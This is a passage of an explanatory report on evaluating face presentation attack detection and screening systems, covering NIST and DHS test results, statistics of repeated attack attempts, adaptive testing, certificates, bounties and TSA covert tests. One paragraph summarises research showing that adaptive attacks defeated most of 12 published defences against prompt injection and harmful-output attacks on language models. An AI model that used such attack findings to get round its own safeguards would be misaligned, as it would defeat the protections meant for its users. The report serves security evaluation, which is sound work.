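| Cyberlink (cyberlink-002) | 4.6% | 18% |
| Alice Biometrics (alice-001) | 18% | 56% |
| Four algorithms with their scores added together | 1.2% | 10% |

Adding four algorithms' scores produced a much lower pooled miss rate than any of them achieved alone; the rate was about a quarter of Cyberlink's. But most of the improvement was on attack types other than type 4. On type 4, the combination missed 10% of attacks and Cyberlink's algorithm alone missed 13%, and the margins of error for those figures overlap. The upgrade would have made little difference to an attacker who used only type 4.

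A supplier can also choose which attack types to advertise. According to Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD, face biometric ID verification*, Alice Biometrics announced that the NIST results further positioned it as a global leader in presentation attack detection. Its algorithm caught every ordinary photo attack and 99% of silicone masks, but missed more than half of the attacks of types 1 and 4.

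The gap is wider for evasion, where the best results on the nine types give a pooled miss rate of about 10% but a miss rate of 62% on the worst type.

The attack type that a system detects worst may be a poor choice for an attacker if it costs a lot, attracts a guard's attention or fails to match the victim. A supplier might reasonably argue that few people will use it. The system's owner can only assess that argument with results for each type, because the pooled figure doesn't show how each type affected it.

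### Searching for a failure

A test set usually counts each picture once, but an attacker may try again. If PAD misses a share m of attacks and the tries are independent, the chance of getting past it at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − m)^k.

If each try has a 5% chance of success, an attacker has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. To keep that chance to 5%, PAD could miss only about 0.5% of attacks. For the hypothetical system, the chance of a success in ten tries is 24% when calculated from the pooled rate of 2.7%, but 75% for an attacker using type 4. An impersonator who gets past PAD would still have to match the victim.

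Independence between tries is a strong assumption. A second picture of the same mask will usually get a similar score, so ten tries with one mask may give an attacker little more chance of success than one. At the opposite extreme from independence, one mask in twenty always gets past presentation attack detection (PAD) and the other nineteen never do, so repeating a try with the same mask achieves nothing. Someone with ten different masks still has a 40% chance of owning one that works, and can then use it on every visit. A tester who shows each mask once would measure a 5% success rate both in this case and when every try has an independent 5% chance of success.

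Testers should record which artefact, such as a mask or photo, appears in each picture and present each artefact several times. If the misses come from a few artefacts, the owner has a repeatable weakness to investigate. If they are spread evenly across artefacts, limiting the number of tries will help more. NIST's published results count pictures rather than individual masks or photos, so they don't show which case applies.

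The difference between fixed and adaptive testing has been largest in research on language models, the software behind chatbots. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 defences against text designed to make these models produce harmful material or carry out an outsider's instructions. Most of the original evaluations had found almost no successful attacks. Attacks that Nasr and colleagues adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. They also note that researchers have regularly broken published defences for image recognition with variants of simple, known attacks. The gap is probably smaller at an airport gate, where attackers get far fewer tries than the thousands they can make against a language model.

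### Attack types that weren't in the set

An attacker can also try a method that neither the developers nor the testers had considered. Researchers test how presentation attack detection (PAD) software handles this by giving it a type of attack that was not in its training data.

In *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) did so with stretchable nylon masks printed with a person's face. They used 28 masks and 100 genuine volunteers, filmed everyone indoors with the same model of phone, and extracted 51,218 attack pictures and 3,760 genuine ones from the footage. Volunteers wore the masks over their faces or on the backs of their heads, and the researchers also put masks on mannequins.

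The researchers tested five published PAD methods that had not been trained on nylon masks. They used four versions of each method, trained on different combinations of public datasets, and averaged the results. The table shows how many genuine pictures each method flagged with its threshold set to miss 5% of the masks.

| Method | Mask on a person's face | Mask on the back of a head | Mask on a mannequin's face |
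|---|---|---|---|
| DGUA | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| CF | 1.9% | 7.8% | 29.5% |
| FLIP | 10.4% | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| LMFD | 16.5% | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| GACD | 32.6% | 35.7% | 32.5% |

DGUA coped well in all three situations, and CF did even better when people wore the masks, so a new attack type doesn't always defeat existing software. The nylon mask may also be less new than it looks. Manasa and colleagues observe that it blurs and stretches the printed face and removes fine texture, and the training pictures of printed photos probably showed similar effects.

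Versions of the same method can perform very differently, which the averages don't show. GACD's equal error rate, the point at which missed attacks and false alarms are equally common, averaged 17.4% for masks on faces, with a standard deviation of 20.8 points. Three versions with errors of about 7% and one with about 49% would produce those figures. A buyer who knows only the method's name can't tell whether the product resembles a good version or a bad one. CF's average of 29.5% on mannequins has an even larger standard deviation, so at least one version probably failed badly.

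Two features of the study make its results hard to apply in practice. Manasa and colleagues set each threshold using the nylon pictures, but the owner of a working system has to choose a threshold before seeing any such mask. They also don't report a face-matching test, so the masks that got past PAD may not have matched the people printed on them.

More recent research tests detectors on unfamiliar attack types by leaving each known type out of training in turn. In *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), the error on the omitted types, measured as the mean of the missed-attack and false-alarm rates, averaged 3.36%. This was the lowest among the methods compared, though results varied considerably between types. *FMA-Net* (2026) describes a multi-sensor detector that averaged 3.17% over nine such tests. On another dataset, it made no errors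 with printed photos or head masks that it hadn't trained on, but did less well with replayed images.

These good results suggest that PAD can learn signs of fakery that different attacks share. But researchers choose the omitted attack type from known ones, some of which resemble each other. Software trained on paper and silicone masks has already learned some of the signs of a hard plastic mask. An attacker looks for a type unlike those in the training set, and will prefer the one with the highest error rate to an average one.

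Researchers keep finding new attacks. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) describes one that uses a face printed on the wearer's shirt, which could succeed when the real face was hidden. The researchers designed a check that compares the positions of things in the picture, and it caught every such attack in their own database. They argue that benchmarks need new attack types to measure presentation attack detection (PAD) properly. But their perfect score also comes from a fixed test set, which contains one kind of shirt attack, and the check was designed for that attack.

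### Routes that the images leave out

Ngan and colleagues note that their test contained no injection attacks and that the stored pictures excluded everything that happens during a live capture, such as the camera adjusting itself or a person responding to an instruction. Each picture showed one cooperative person, roughly centred, with a neutral expression.

Some of these omissions make a complete product look worse than it is. A device with a depth sensor, or an app that asks people to turn their heads, may catch attacks that software can't detect in one still picture. Even a short video helped some algorithms. On 79 impersonation attacks for which NIST had both a still and a video, one algorithm from the developer STCON missed 3% with the stills and 1% with the videos. Another developer's algorithm got worse, going from 1% to 4%. With so few attacks, a single miss changes the rate by more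 than one percentage point.

Routes that bypass the tested part of the system have the opposite effect. Suppose that PAD at an online sign-up service misses 5% of presentation attacks and all injection attacks, and that nothing else catches them. If 30% of attackers use injection, the service misses 33.5% of all attacks:

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 100% = 33.5%.

Even PAD that caught every presentation attack would only reduce this to 30%. The figures are invented, but the calculation shows why a very good PAD score can have little to do with how much fraud gets through.

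Lookalikes with borrowed passports are also missing from PAD test sets, so the owner needs a separate test of face matching for them.

### Software that fits the test too well

Developers learn from the attacks they can obtain, and many researchers have trained and tested software on the same few public datasets. The software can then learn features specific to one dataset, such as the camera, the lighting or the printer used to make its photos.

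In *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026) measured the effect on four well-known datasets of printed and replayed photos and videos. They trained each detector on one dataset, chose its threshold using data from the same source, and tested it on all four. Most detectors were large general-purpose image models with a small PAD layer added, and two were specialist PAD systems. Each figure is the average of the missed-attack and false-alarm rates, so guessing would score about 50%.

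| Detector | Error on its own dataset | Error on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| InternViT-6B (general) | 1.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepPixBiS (specialist) | 3.4% | 43.1% |
| FSFM-FAS (specialist) | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (general) | 12.6% | 31.6% |

After training on one of the datasets, DeepPixBiS had an error rate of 0% on that dataset but 47% to 61% on the other three. A buyer comparing scores on familiar data would have strongly preferred DeepPixBiS to the CLIP model, but CLIP did better on unfamiliar data. The datasets mostly contained the same broad kinds of attack, so much of the increase in errors came from changes in cameras, lighting and materials that an attacker wouldn't have to plan.

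Better training can reduce this problem considerably. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing*, Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on three of the same datasets and tested it on the fourth. Its error averaged 7.6%, compared with 1.3% for the best existing method they list. When they trained it on only two datasets, its error was 8% on one of the remaining two and 12% on the other. Lorenz and colleagues accept that their poor results are partly due to limited training data and to their decision to leave the general-purpose models largely unchanged.

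The two sets of figures also differ in how the researchers chose the threshold. Feng and colleagues set theirs where the two error rates were equal on the test data, which requires labelled attacks from the new location. An owner rarely has these at the start. Lorenz and colleagues kept the old threshold, which is closer to using a product at its factory setting. An owner can expect results between the two, and can move towards the better figures by collecting genuine pictures from their own cameras and using them to choose a threshold that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate.

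NIST limited tuning by keeping its test images private, withholding the attack names and allowing each developer only two algorithms. But it sent developers a report card after testing each algorithm, so some may have used the first result to improve their second entry. Two tries still give much less opportunity for tuning than a public dataset that anyone can test against thousands of times.

### What a fixed set is good for

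Fixed test sets remain useful because every product faces the same pictures. Ngan and colleagues chose offline testing because it is uniform, fair and repeatable on a large scale. If two products faced different groups of live attackers, one might score better because its attackers made less effort.

A fixed set can also measure small error rates, which is hard to do with live tests. If 50 live attacks all fail, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%. With no misses in NIST's 1,417 ordinary photo attacks, the limit is about 0.2%. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent. Running 1,417 live attacks against each of 82 algorithms would have been very expensive.

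Owners of working systems can use fixed test sets to catch regressions, where an update damages an ability the system already had. For example, an update that improves mask detection may make the system worse at detecting printed photos. Running the old and new versions on the same pictures shows which attacks the new one has started to miss. Without the stored pictures, the owner might discover the problem only after someone got through with a method the system had blocked for years.

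A bad result is also more conclusive than a good one, which only shows that the software catches the pictures in the test set. If software misses 13% of a known attack type under fair conditions, attackers can exploit that weakness without inventing anything new, and the owner doesn't need a harder test before acting.

A buyer can learn more from a fixed test by asking for the miss rate on each attack type, at one threshold chosen before the test, and the number of different artefacts and people in the test. The tester should withhold some attack types from the developer and vary the presentation of familiar ones, as NIST did by zooming in on the photos. The tester should also add attacks discovered in service, but keep the old pictures in a separate, unchanged part of the set so that scores from different years remain comparable.

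## Designing a test in which the attackers can learn

In an adaptive test, testers get a working screening system, a budget and permission to change their methods each time they fail. The test measures how much effort they need to get through. A test on stored pictures can't measure this, because whoever made the attack never finds out that the software rejected it. But the result of an adaptive test depends on the testers. A good product attacked by a skilled team can look worse than a bad product attacked by a clumsy one, so an owner who wants to compare two products has to fix the other conditions in advance.

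### Freeze the system

The owner should fix the software version, the thresholds, the camera, the lighting, the number of tries allowed and the operators' instructions before the attacks begin. A supplier that runs software on its own servers can update it without the testers noticing. The Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), a large test that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began in 2025, had suppliers hand in a packaged copy of their face-matching software by a deadline, according to Biometric Update's *US selfie biometrics test RIVR running*.

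Changing the threshold midway through a test invalidates the result. Suppose that 12 of the first 150 attacks succeed, the supplier tightens the threshold, and none of the next 150 succeed. The pooled success rate is 4%. If the testers measured false alarms only in the first week, before the change, and found a rate of 1%, they will report 4% attack success and 1% false alarms, a combination that neither version of the product achieved. The first version let through 8% of attacks, and the second may have stopped far more than 1% of honest people.

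The supplier can choose the threshold, provided it does so before the test and the testers check the effect. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial PAD products on 634 paid volunteers, all of them genuine users. Each supplier had set its product to flag 1% of genuine pictures. In good office light, seven of the nine stayed below 3% on all three phones in the test, but one flagged 44% on its worst phone. In dim light, only one product stayed below 3%. Another, which had no false alarms in office light, flagged 66% of pictures on an iPhone and 4% on a Samsung in dim light. An owner who froze the software but let the lighting vary could easily mistake the effect of lighting for a change in security.

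### Decide what the testers know, spend and see

The threat model determines most of the test's design. If real attackers could buy a copy of the product, the testers should have one to practise on. The test should set separate limits on their working hours, materials and attempts against the real system, because a home selfie check may allow hundreds of attempts and an airport gate only a few.

The owner also has to decide what testers see after each try. Showing them the PAD score speeds up their learning, so the result overstates the danger from attackers who see only whether a gate opens. Limiting testers to that same information is more realistic but uses more of the budget. With enough money, the owner can run both arrangements with similar teams and use the difference in results to estimate how much hiding the score protects the system.

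Weak testers are the most likely reason for a falsely reassuring result. Staff who earn the same whether or not they beat the system have little reason to persist after the first week, so a bonus for each working method helps. It also helps to have each team first attack an older product with a known weakness. If a team can't find that weakness, its failure against the new product is very little evidence that the product is secure.

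### Let them revise, then check what they found

Testers should be able to change the material, the fit, the lighting and the person wearing the artefact, and try again. This departs from ordinary laboratory practice. According to an undated NIST presentation that applies the standard's reporting format to a test of fingerprint sensors, testers did not alter how they made the artefacts, and studying alterations would require a different evaluation.

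Revision gives a team many tries, some of which may succeed by luck. If a team makes 40 masks, tries each once, and every try has a 5% chance of success, about two will get through. Reporting those two as masks that defeat the system would be wrong. The test therefore needs a second phase, in which the team stops changing the method, makes a fresh copy of the mask and presents it a fixed number of times, on different days and with different wearers. If 12 of 20 such tries succeed, the method's true success rate is probably between 36% and 81%, which is imprecise but enough to show that the method works.

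The log should record which earlier artefact each new one is based on. Otherwise, ten small variations on one successful mask will look like ten separate discoveries.

### Keep some attack types from the developer

Howard and colleagues argue that tests of commercial products need pictures that are new or that the tester has kept secret. An adaptive test must also keep its artefacts secret. But if the product sends each picture to the supplier's servers for analysis, the supplier receives a copy of every attack while the test is still running. The tester can avoid this by running a packaged copy of the product on their own machines.

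The tester has to withhold the whole type of mask from training, and preferably use a different maker too. If only a few pictures of a familiar mask are held back, software that has learned from the others will probably recognise them.

The developer will want the successful artefacts to fix the product, and should get some of them, but they become training material once handed over. The tester can hand over the masks from one workshop and use another's to check whether the fix also works on masks the developer hasn't seen. For the same reason, a product's results against its supplier's own attacks are weak evidence of how it will handle unfamiliar ones. FaceTec, which sells face PAD, says in its *Liveness Security Report* that an internal team has made tens of millions of attacks over seven years, and that the company trained its software on them.

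### Set a stopping rule and count what is independent

The owner has to decide in advance when the test ends, for example after 160 hours of work per team. A supplier who can stop the test at any time can choose a moment when the figures look good. Stopping at the attackers' first success is also a mistake, because it leaves no time to find out whether the success was luck.

If n independent tries all fail, the highest success rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

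(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

With 300 tries the limit is 1%, with 100 it is 3%, and with 30 it is nearly 10%. One success in 300 tries raises the limit to about 1.6%.

Those limits need independent tries. Testers who present three masks 100 times each have made 300 tries, but they've learned about only three masks. If a given mask either always works or never does, the test contains three observations, and 63% of all such masks could still get through. Real masks fall somewhere between that extreme and full independence. Statisticians describe the position with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if tries with the same mask are no more alike than tries with different masks, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With m tries per mask, n tries are worth about

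n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The table gives the resulting limits when all 300 tries fail.

| How the testers used 300 tries | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 masks, 100 tries each | 1% | 10% | 40% | 63% |
| 30 masks, 10 tries each | 1% | 1.9% | 5.3% | 9.5% |
| 300 masks, 1 try each | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Even a small correlation, ρ, between tries with the same mask makes the three-mask test ten times less informative. When every try fails, the tester can't estimate ρ from the results and has to use a value from earlier tests or assume a pessimistic one. Adding masks is nearly always a better use of the budget than adding tries per mask, but 300 masks from one workshop may share a flaw, in which case the sample size is the number of workshops rather than the number of masks.

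This arithmetic doesn't apply while testers are still revising, because each try depends on the ones before it. The independent unit in that phase is the team. If five teams each spend 160 hours and fail, as many as 45% of similar teams might still succeed. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 failed teams, which almost nobody can afford. An adaptive test is therefore much better at finding weaknesses than at proving there are none.

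### Report success against effort

The simplest measure of effort is the number of times an attacker has to show an artefact to the camera. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024) uses this measure. One of the detectors it covers missed 1% to 4% of attacks, depending on the test set, and the paper converts this into 25 to 100 showings for a possible success. The conversion assumes that the showings are independent. It also ignores how long they take. An attacker might manage 100 showings in an evening at home, but would need years of travel to do the same at an airport.

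Hours of work are more useful when attackers can learn. In this invented report, eight teams each had 160 hours for each attack type.

| Attack type | Teams with a working method after 10 hours | After 40 hours | After 160 hours | Success per try with the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos and screens | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Silicone masks | 0 | 2 | 5 | 35% |
| Type withheld from the developer | 1 | 4 | 6 | 60% |

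The owner can compare these hours with what an attacker would gain. A week's work may deter someone who wants a free trial account but not a smuggling ring. The three teams that failed with silicone masks might have succeeded with more time, so the report should describe them as unsuccessful within 160 hours. It should also separate the time spent inventing a method from the time needed to repeat it, since someone who buys a finished mask doesn't have to invent the method.

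The table should appear with a false-alarm rate measured using the same version, threshold and lighting, because a system that rejects everybody would also stop all eight teams. Estimating that rate requires a reasonably large sample. If 6 of 600 honest volunteers set off an alarm, the true rate could be from about 0.4% to 2.2%.

Testers must also decide how to count cases where the software gives no answer. Howard and colleagues counted these against the product when the person was genuine, which makes sense if no answer means rejection. But some services send unanswered cases to a less strict manual check. An attacker can then crash the software on purpose to reach that check, so the tester should follow the case through it before counting the attack as a failure.

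### The Homeland Security rally

The rally is the most complete public test of remote identity checks, the kind a bank runs when a customer opens an account on a phone. DHS's Science and Technology Directorate held it at the Maryland Test Facility, where in 2024 it had run a predecessor, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration. Each of the three tracks tested one part of the check. DHS set a minimum "threshold" and a stricter "goal" for each measure. It gave the products aliases, but several suppliers have since identified themselves.

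| Track | Products | Met every threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Matching a selfie to the photo on an ID | 16 | 10 |
| 2. Telling genuine IDs from fakes | 7 | 1 |
| 3. PAD, active | 6 | 1 |
| 3. PAD, passive | 12 | 1 |

In the first track, 1,632 volunteers used three models of phone, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Five of the 16 products met every goal. Three failed to match more than half of genuine users. A facility researcher suggested in Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* that this may have been partly due to how those products were configured.

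The most important result for security is that the median product's false match rate rose 11-fold when DHS compared people of similar demographics instead of random pairs. Only seven of the 16 products had acceptable rates in this comparison. Random pairs include many that no impostor would attempt, such as a young man with an old woman's licence. If an owner sets the threshold for one false match in 10,000 random pairs, an 11-fold rise means that an impostor who adapts only by picking a victim of the same general description would be falsely matched about once in 900 attempts.

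One supplier, Shufti, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons between demographically similar people, or one in 5,000. Paravision reported 26 in nearly 8 million impostor comparisons of all kinds, and it was the only supplier to stay below one in 10,000 for the similar pairs. Comparing each of the 1,632 volunteers' selfies with every other volunteer's ID, on each of three phones, would give just under 8 million comparisons. If the test was run this way, one pair of lookalikes could produce six false matches, and all 26 could come from as few as five pairs of people. The rate is still very low, but the comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same 1,632 faces.

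A Homeland Security Investigations laboratory helped supply the fakes for the document track, and five of the seven products accepted too many of them, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

| Product | Genuine IDs rejected | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DVS 6 | Met the threshold | Met the goal |
| DVS 3 | Not reported | Just under 5.7%, within the threshold |
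| DVS 5 | 0.6% | 13.8% |
| DVS 4 | Over 97% | Over 10% |

DVS 4 accepted fewer than 3% of genuine IDs and more than 10% of fakes, so it did worse than chance, and a forger was at least three times as likely to be accepted as an honest customer. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), a webinar from a supplier that claims success in the rally, reports that nearly half the products did no better than chance. An attacker facing such a service may find it easier to forge the card and show his own face, which no PAD product will flag.

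On the third track, only one of the 12 passive PAD products, Paravision's, met the threshold for missed attacks. It missed 1.7% of attacks and flagged under 0.5% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Eight of the 12 had acceptable false-alarm rates, so most suppliers had apparently either tuned their products to avoid annoying customers or had no setting that would meet both limits. Among the six active products, Identy's missed no attacks but flagged 6% of genuine users, one point over the limit. Idemia's met every threshold, missing 3.3% of attacks and flagging 4.8% of genuine users. Both of Idemia's figures would have failed the 3% benchmarks that DHS used in 2024, so a buyer should ask for the error rates behind any claim that a product met every threshold.

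The 2024 test graded its attacks by sophistication. According to Facephi, one of the suppliers tested, Class A attacks used printed photos and pictures on screens, Class B used paper masks and replayed video, and Class C required specialised hardware and a large investment. Of 12 combinations of active product and phone system, 10 met the benchmark for Class A, but only six did for the harder classes. No active product met the benchmark for false alarms, with rates from 3.5% to 58.6%, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. DHS kept the same classes for the active part of the rally.

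Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that one product got 88% of photo and screen attacks wrong, compared with a median of 2%. Two active and two passive products stopped every attack. If one of these products had faced all of the roughly 1,200 attacks in the test, and the attacks were independent, the upper confidence limit on its true miss rate would be about 0.25%. The limit would be higher if many attacks used the same few artefacts.

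Aliases can also mislead, because different products can have the same one. The PAD-P9 that stopped every attack in 2024 was ID R&D's product, according to the company's page for *IDLive® Face*, but the PAD-P9 in the rally was Paravision's.

### How far the rally's attackers could adapt

DHS scored passive PAD products on pictures it had already collected and the developers hadn't seen, so that part was a fixed test in which attackers couldn't adapt. For the active products, testers performed new attacks in front of a phone, so they could have learned as they went. But the public accounts describe graded classes of artefact and a count of how many got through. They mention no team that rebuilt its masks after studying one product's rejections, and they don't give the hours worked. The missed-attack rates are best read as the success of prepared attacks against a product the attacker hasn't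 studied. Against attackers who learn, the 11 passive products that fell short would almost certainly do worse, and Paravision's 1.7% is probably a minimum.

The developers, by contrast, had time to learn between rounds. Biometric Update's *DHS S&T invites applications for ID document authenticity track of RIVR* quotes DHS as saying that the 2024 test "gave companies clear targets for improvement". Setting such targets is a good way to raise the general standard of products, and it's one reason to run these tests. But scores that rise from round to round could reflect either better security or familiarity with the way DHS tests.

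Singal (2026) reports in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* that the second rally includes deepfakes and harder datasets, and that DHS plans to run recurring tests and to name suppliers alongside their results in the third rally. Harder datasets will help only until developers catch up with them. Buyers would learn more from a small addition in which DHS gives one team a month with each of the best few products and publishes how long the team took to get through.

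### Certificates, competitions, automated suites and bounties

Most owners will never commission a full adaptive test, and will rely on evidence that somebody else has produced.

| Source of evidence | What an attacker can learn during it | What a buyer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Usually little, since the laboratory works through set levels of attack | The product stopped a certain list of attacks |
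| Competition between detectors | Nothing, since the organisers prepare the attacks beforehand | How products rank on attacks they may not have seen |
| Automated suite | A great deal, over thousands of scored tries | Whether computed changes to a picture defeat the software |
| Bounty | As much as the product reveals and the attacker's patience allows | Little, unless someone wins |

ISO/IEC 30107-3 specifies how laboratories should test PAD and report the results. Paravision's *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta* explains that the standard doesn't set attack levels or pass marks, so the laboratory iBeta sets its own. To pass, a product must miss no attacks, but it is often allowed to flag up to 15% of genuine users. Paravision did well in the rally and has an interest in promoting it, but its warning about false alarms is fair, because some certified products would flag too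 many genuine users to be tolerable at a busy gate.

The laboratory publishes only the passes, so a buyer can't see how many attempts a supplier needed. A product that misses 1% of attacks has a 22% chance of stopping all of 150 independent attacks. A supplier allowed to keep resubmitting it unchanged would need about five attempts, on average, to pass.

The number of attacks behind a certificate matters as well. FaceTec's *3rd Party Testing Report* (2025) lists a certificate for a test in which the company's software rejected all 48 injection attacks. Even if the 48 were independent, the true success rate of such attacks could be as high as 6%. Another entry reports 200 hours of unsuccessful attempts to break into a named version of the software. This is closer to measuring success against effort and is more informative for a buyer, although the number of testers and a description of what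 they knew would make it more useful.

In competitions, the contestants are usually the defenders. In the *Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (2025), developers entered detectors for fake ID cards, and one track rewarded detectors that generalised well. Such contests can include attack types that the developers haven't seen, which makes them useful for choosing between products. An organiser could then make attackers the contestants by freezing the winning detector and offering a second prize to whoever gets past it.

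An automated suite runs the same kind of search that researchers use to design face patterns. It improves its attacks faster than any human team and takes almost no effort to repeat after each update. But it changes pixels in a file, and success there doesn't reliably predict success in front of a camera, as the face-paint trials showed. If the suite's attacks fail, the system may still be weak, because some defences only disrupt the suite's calculations, and a person who noticed this could work around them.

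Bounties come closest to real conditions, because outsiders choose their own methods and work for a reward. FaceTec counts more than 110,000 attacks in its bounty programme, compared with about 3,300 in iBeta's first two levels of testing. The larger number is less impressive than it looks, because a few curious people holding up the same photo could account for much of it, and the count doesn't include the attackers' hours, skills or artefacts. The software may also have changed many times during the programme.

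An unclaimed reward of $10,000 suggests that nobody who tried could break the system for much less than $10,000 of their own time. It doesn't show whether the system would stop a criminal who expects to steal $1 million and would lose money by reporting the method. The owner can learn more from a bounty by keeping one version of the system in place for a stated period, requiring entrants to log their hours and artefacts, and paying a small sum for well-documented failures. Even then, a bounty tests the software but not the officer beside the gate, who can only be tested covertly.

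## Measuring detection in a system already in service

In a screening system's records, an attacker who gets through looks the same as everyone else who does. The operator can investigate each alarm and count the false ones, but needs another source of information to count the misses.

Large screening systems have run for years without a measure of detection. Secure Flight is the US programme that checks airline passengers' details against government watchlists. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had no measure of how many listed passengers the programme missed, although identifying them accurately was one of its goals. In April 2015, TSA was still working out what to measure.

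### When the number of catches falls

Suppose a checkpoint usually catches eight of the ten attackers who come each month, and then one month it catches four. The number of attackers may have fallen to five, with the system still detecting 80% of them and missing one. Or ten attackers may still have come, with detection down to 40% and six getting through. The log shows four catches in either case, so a manager who sees only the log may mistake a drop in detection for a drop in attacks.

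A fall in catches may also be luck. If attackers arrive at random and the checkpoint catches eight a month on average, about one month in ten will have four catches or fewer even if nothing has changed. A total of 12 or fewer over three months would happen by luck only about once in 200 times, so a lasting fall needs another explanation.

In a covert test, the operator's or an inspector's own people try to get past the system unannounced. These tests can separate the explanations because the number of attackers is known. At 80% detection, 50 tests should produce about 40 catches, and at 40% about 20. Luck might shift either figure by six or seven, which still leaves a clear gap. Ten tests would be too few, because they should produce eight catches or four, and a result of six would be almost equally likely at either detection rate.

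The tests also give a rough estimate of the number of real attackers. If the system catches 20 of 50 testers and four real attackers in the same month, about ten attackers probably came (4 ÷ 0.4). With only 50 tests, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 28% to 54%, which gives a range of about seven to 14 attackers. The full range is wider because the number of real attackers caught also depends partly on chance.

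All of this assumes that testers use the same methods as attackers. Suppose attackers switch from wearing masks to borrowing passports from people who look like them, while testers still wear masks. The system catches 40 of the 50 testers but misses more of the attackers, and its owner wrongly concludes that half the attackers have gone away. A test programme therefore needs some methods that stay the same from year to year, to show trends, and others that testers change as they learn.

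### Running covert tests

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), an audit of TSA's programmes, is the best public account of how to run such tests and how they go wrong. Two TSA offices were sending people through airport checkpoints with hidden mock weapons and explosives. The Inspection office tested the whole checkpoint, including the equipment and the procedures. Security Operations tested only whether officers followed the procedures, and about 80 teams based at the airports did most of its testing.

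TSA's Security Operations ran about 12,000 tests in the 2017 fiscal year. To check the local teams' results, it sent headquarters staff to airports to repeat some of the tests. In three successive six-month periods, officers at passenger checkpoints caught a smaller share of the headquarters testers than of the local ones, and the gap exceeded TSA's limit for reliable data. For checked baggage, the headquarters and local results agreed well enough.

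The most likely reason is that officers knew when a local test was happening. At one airport, the official running the tests routinely stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, an officer told GAO that colleagues often recognised the test bag because the team used the same one every time. Officers passed every local test that GAO watched but failed many of the headquarters tests. Officers have good reason to warn each other, since anyone who fails a test must by law retrain before doing that job again. Yet TSA was sending the local teams' detection rates to the White House budget office every quarter as its measure of performance.

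Leaks can also come from senior officials. Defense Daily covered a March 2009 inspector general's report on a message sent over a TSA network. The message described two covert testers, how they travelled and what was odd about the woman's ID. An official tried to recall it within 14 minutes, but never told the inspector general that the tests were compromised.

The Inspection office used better methods, many of which would suit a face gate. Its staff picked airports at random across regions and sizes, and told the local director only just before starting. They tested several checkpoints simultaneously and then left, because once one checkpoint knows about a test, nothing reliably stops the news from spreading. Testers couldn't return to an airport within a set period, and had a cover story for their trip. Headquarters experts prepared every item and hid it in the same way each time. The office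 decided before testing which results to exclude, such as those from officers who had already met the same item, so that nobody could discard awkward results afterwards.

These habits limit how fast an owner can test. Fifty tests at one checkpoint in one week would not stay secret, so they have to be spread over many sites and shifts. The sample-size arithmetic given earlier determines how many independent attempts such a set counts as. But at ten tests a month, the owner of the imaginary checkpoint needs five months to complete 50, and at 40% detection 30 attackers will have got through in that time. It makes sense to test a little all year, at varying hours, and to bring tests forward when catches fall.

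TSA's Security Operations office chose what to test mainly by its managers' judgement about which procedures officers tended to get wrong. TSA's risk assessment for 2016 listed 20 attacks that could come through the lanes where pre-approved passengers get lighter checks, but only one of the office's 30 test scenarios for 2017 used those lanes. An adaptive adversary looks for gaps like this. Test designers should start from the threat model, and some of them should be people who didn't write the procedures and don't report to the site's manager.

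The record of each test should show where the attempt succeeded, whether at capture, at presentation attack detection (PAD), at comparison or with the officer. Inspection's forms listed things a tester could see, such as whether the X-ray operator stopped the belt. Security Operations asked its testers to decide whether an officer had failed because he or she lacked knowledge, lacked skill or didn't think the step was important. GAO found that testers tended to pick one of these three causes by default after ruling out the other two, which makes the answers nearly useless for planning training.

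Watchlist cameras are easier to test than gates. The operator adds photos of consenting volunteers to the list and has the volunteers walk past on ordinary days, some with hats or new beards. If the alerts go to the officers as though they were real, the operator also learns whether anyone acts on them.

### What tests at US airports have found

TSA and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), classify detection rates, so the public record consists of leaks, testimony and descriptions of the tests. ABC News made public the 2015 and 2017 rates in the table, which also appear in Inserra (2015), *TSA Failures Point to Need for Private Airport Security*, and Fortune (2017). The 2025 finding comes from CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy*. The 2026 entry comes from Bureaucracy Times' *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (2026),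 an opinionated article about an official audit.

| Tests | Run by | What is public | What is classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock weapons, 2015 | DHS inspector general | 67 of 70 got through (leak) | Official results and specific weaknesses |
| Mock knives, guns and explosives, 2017 | DHS inspector general | Around 80% got through (leak) | Official results and eight recommendations |
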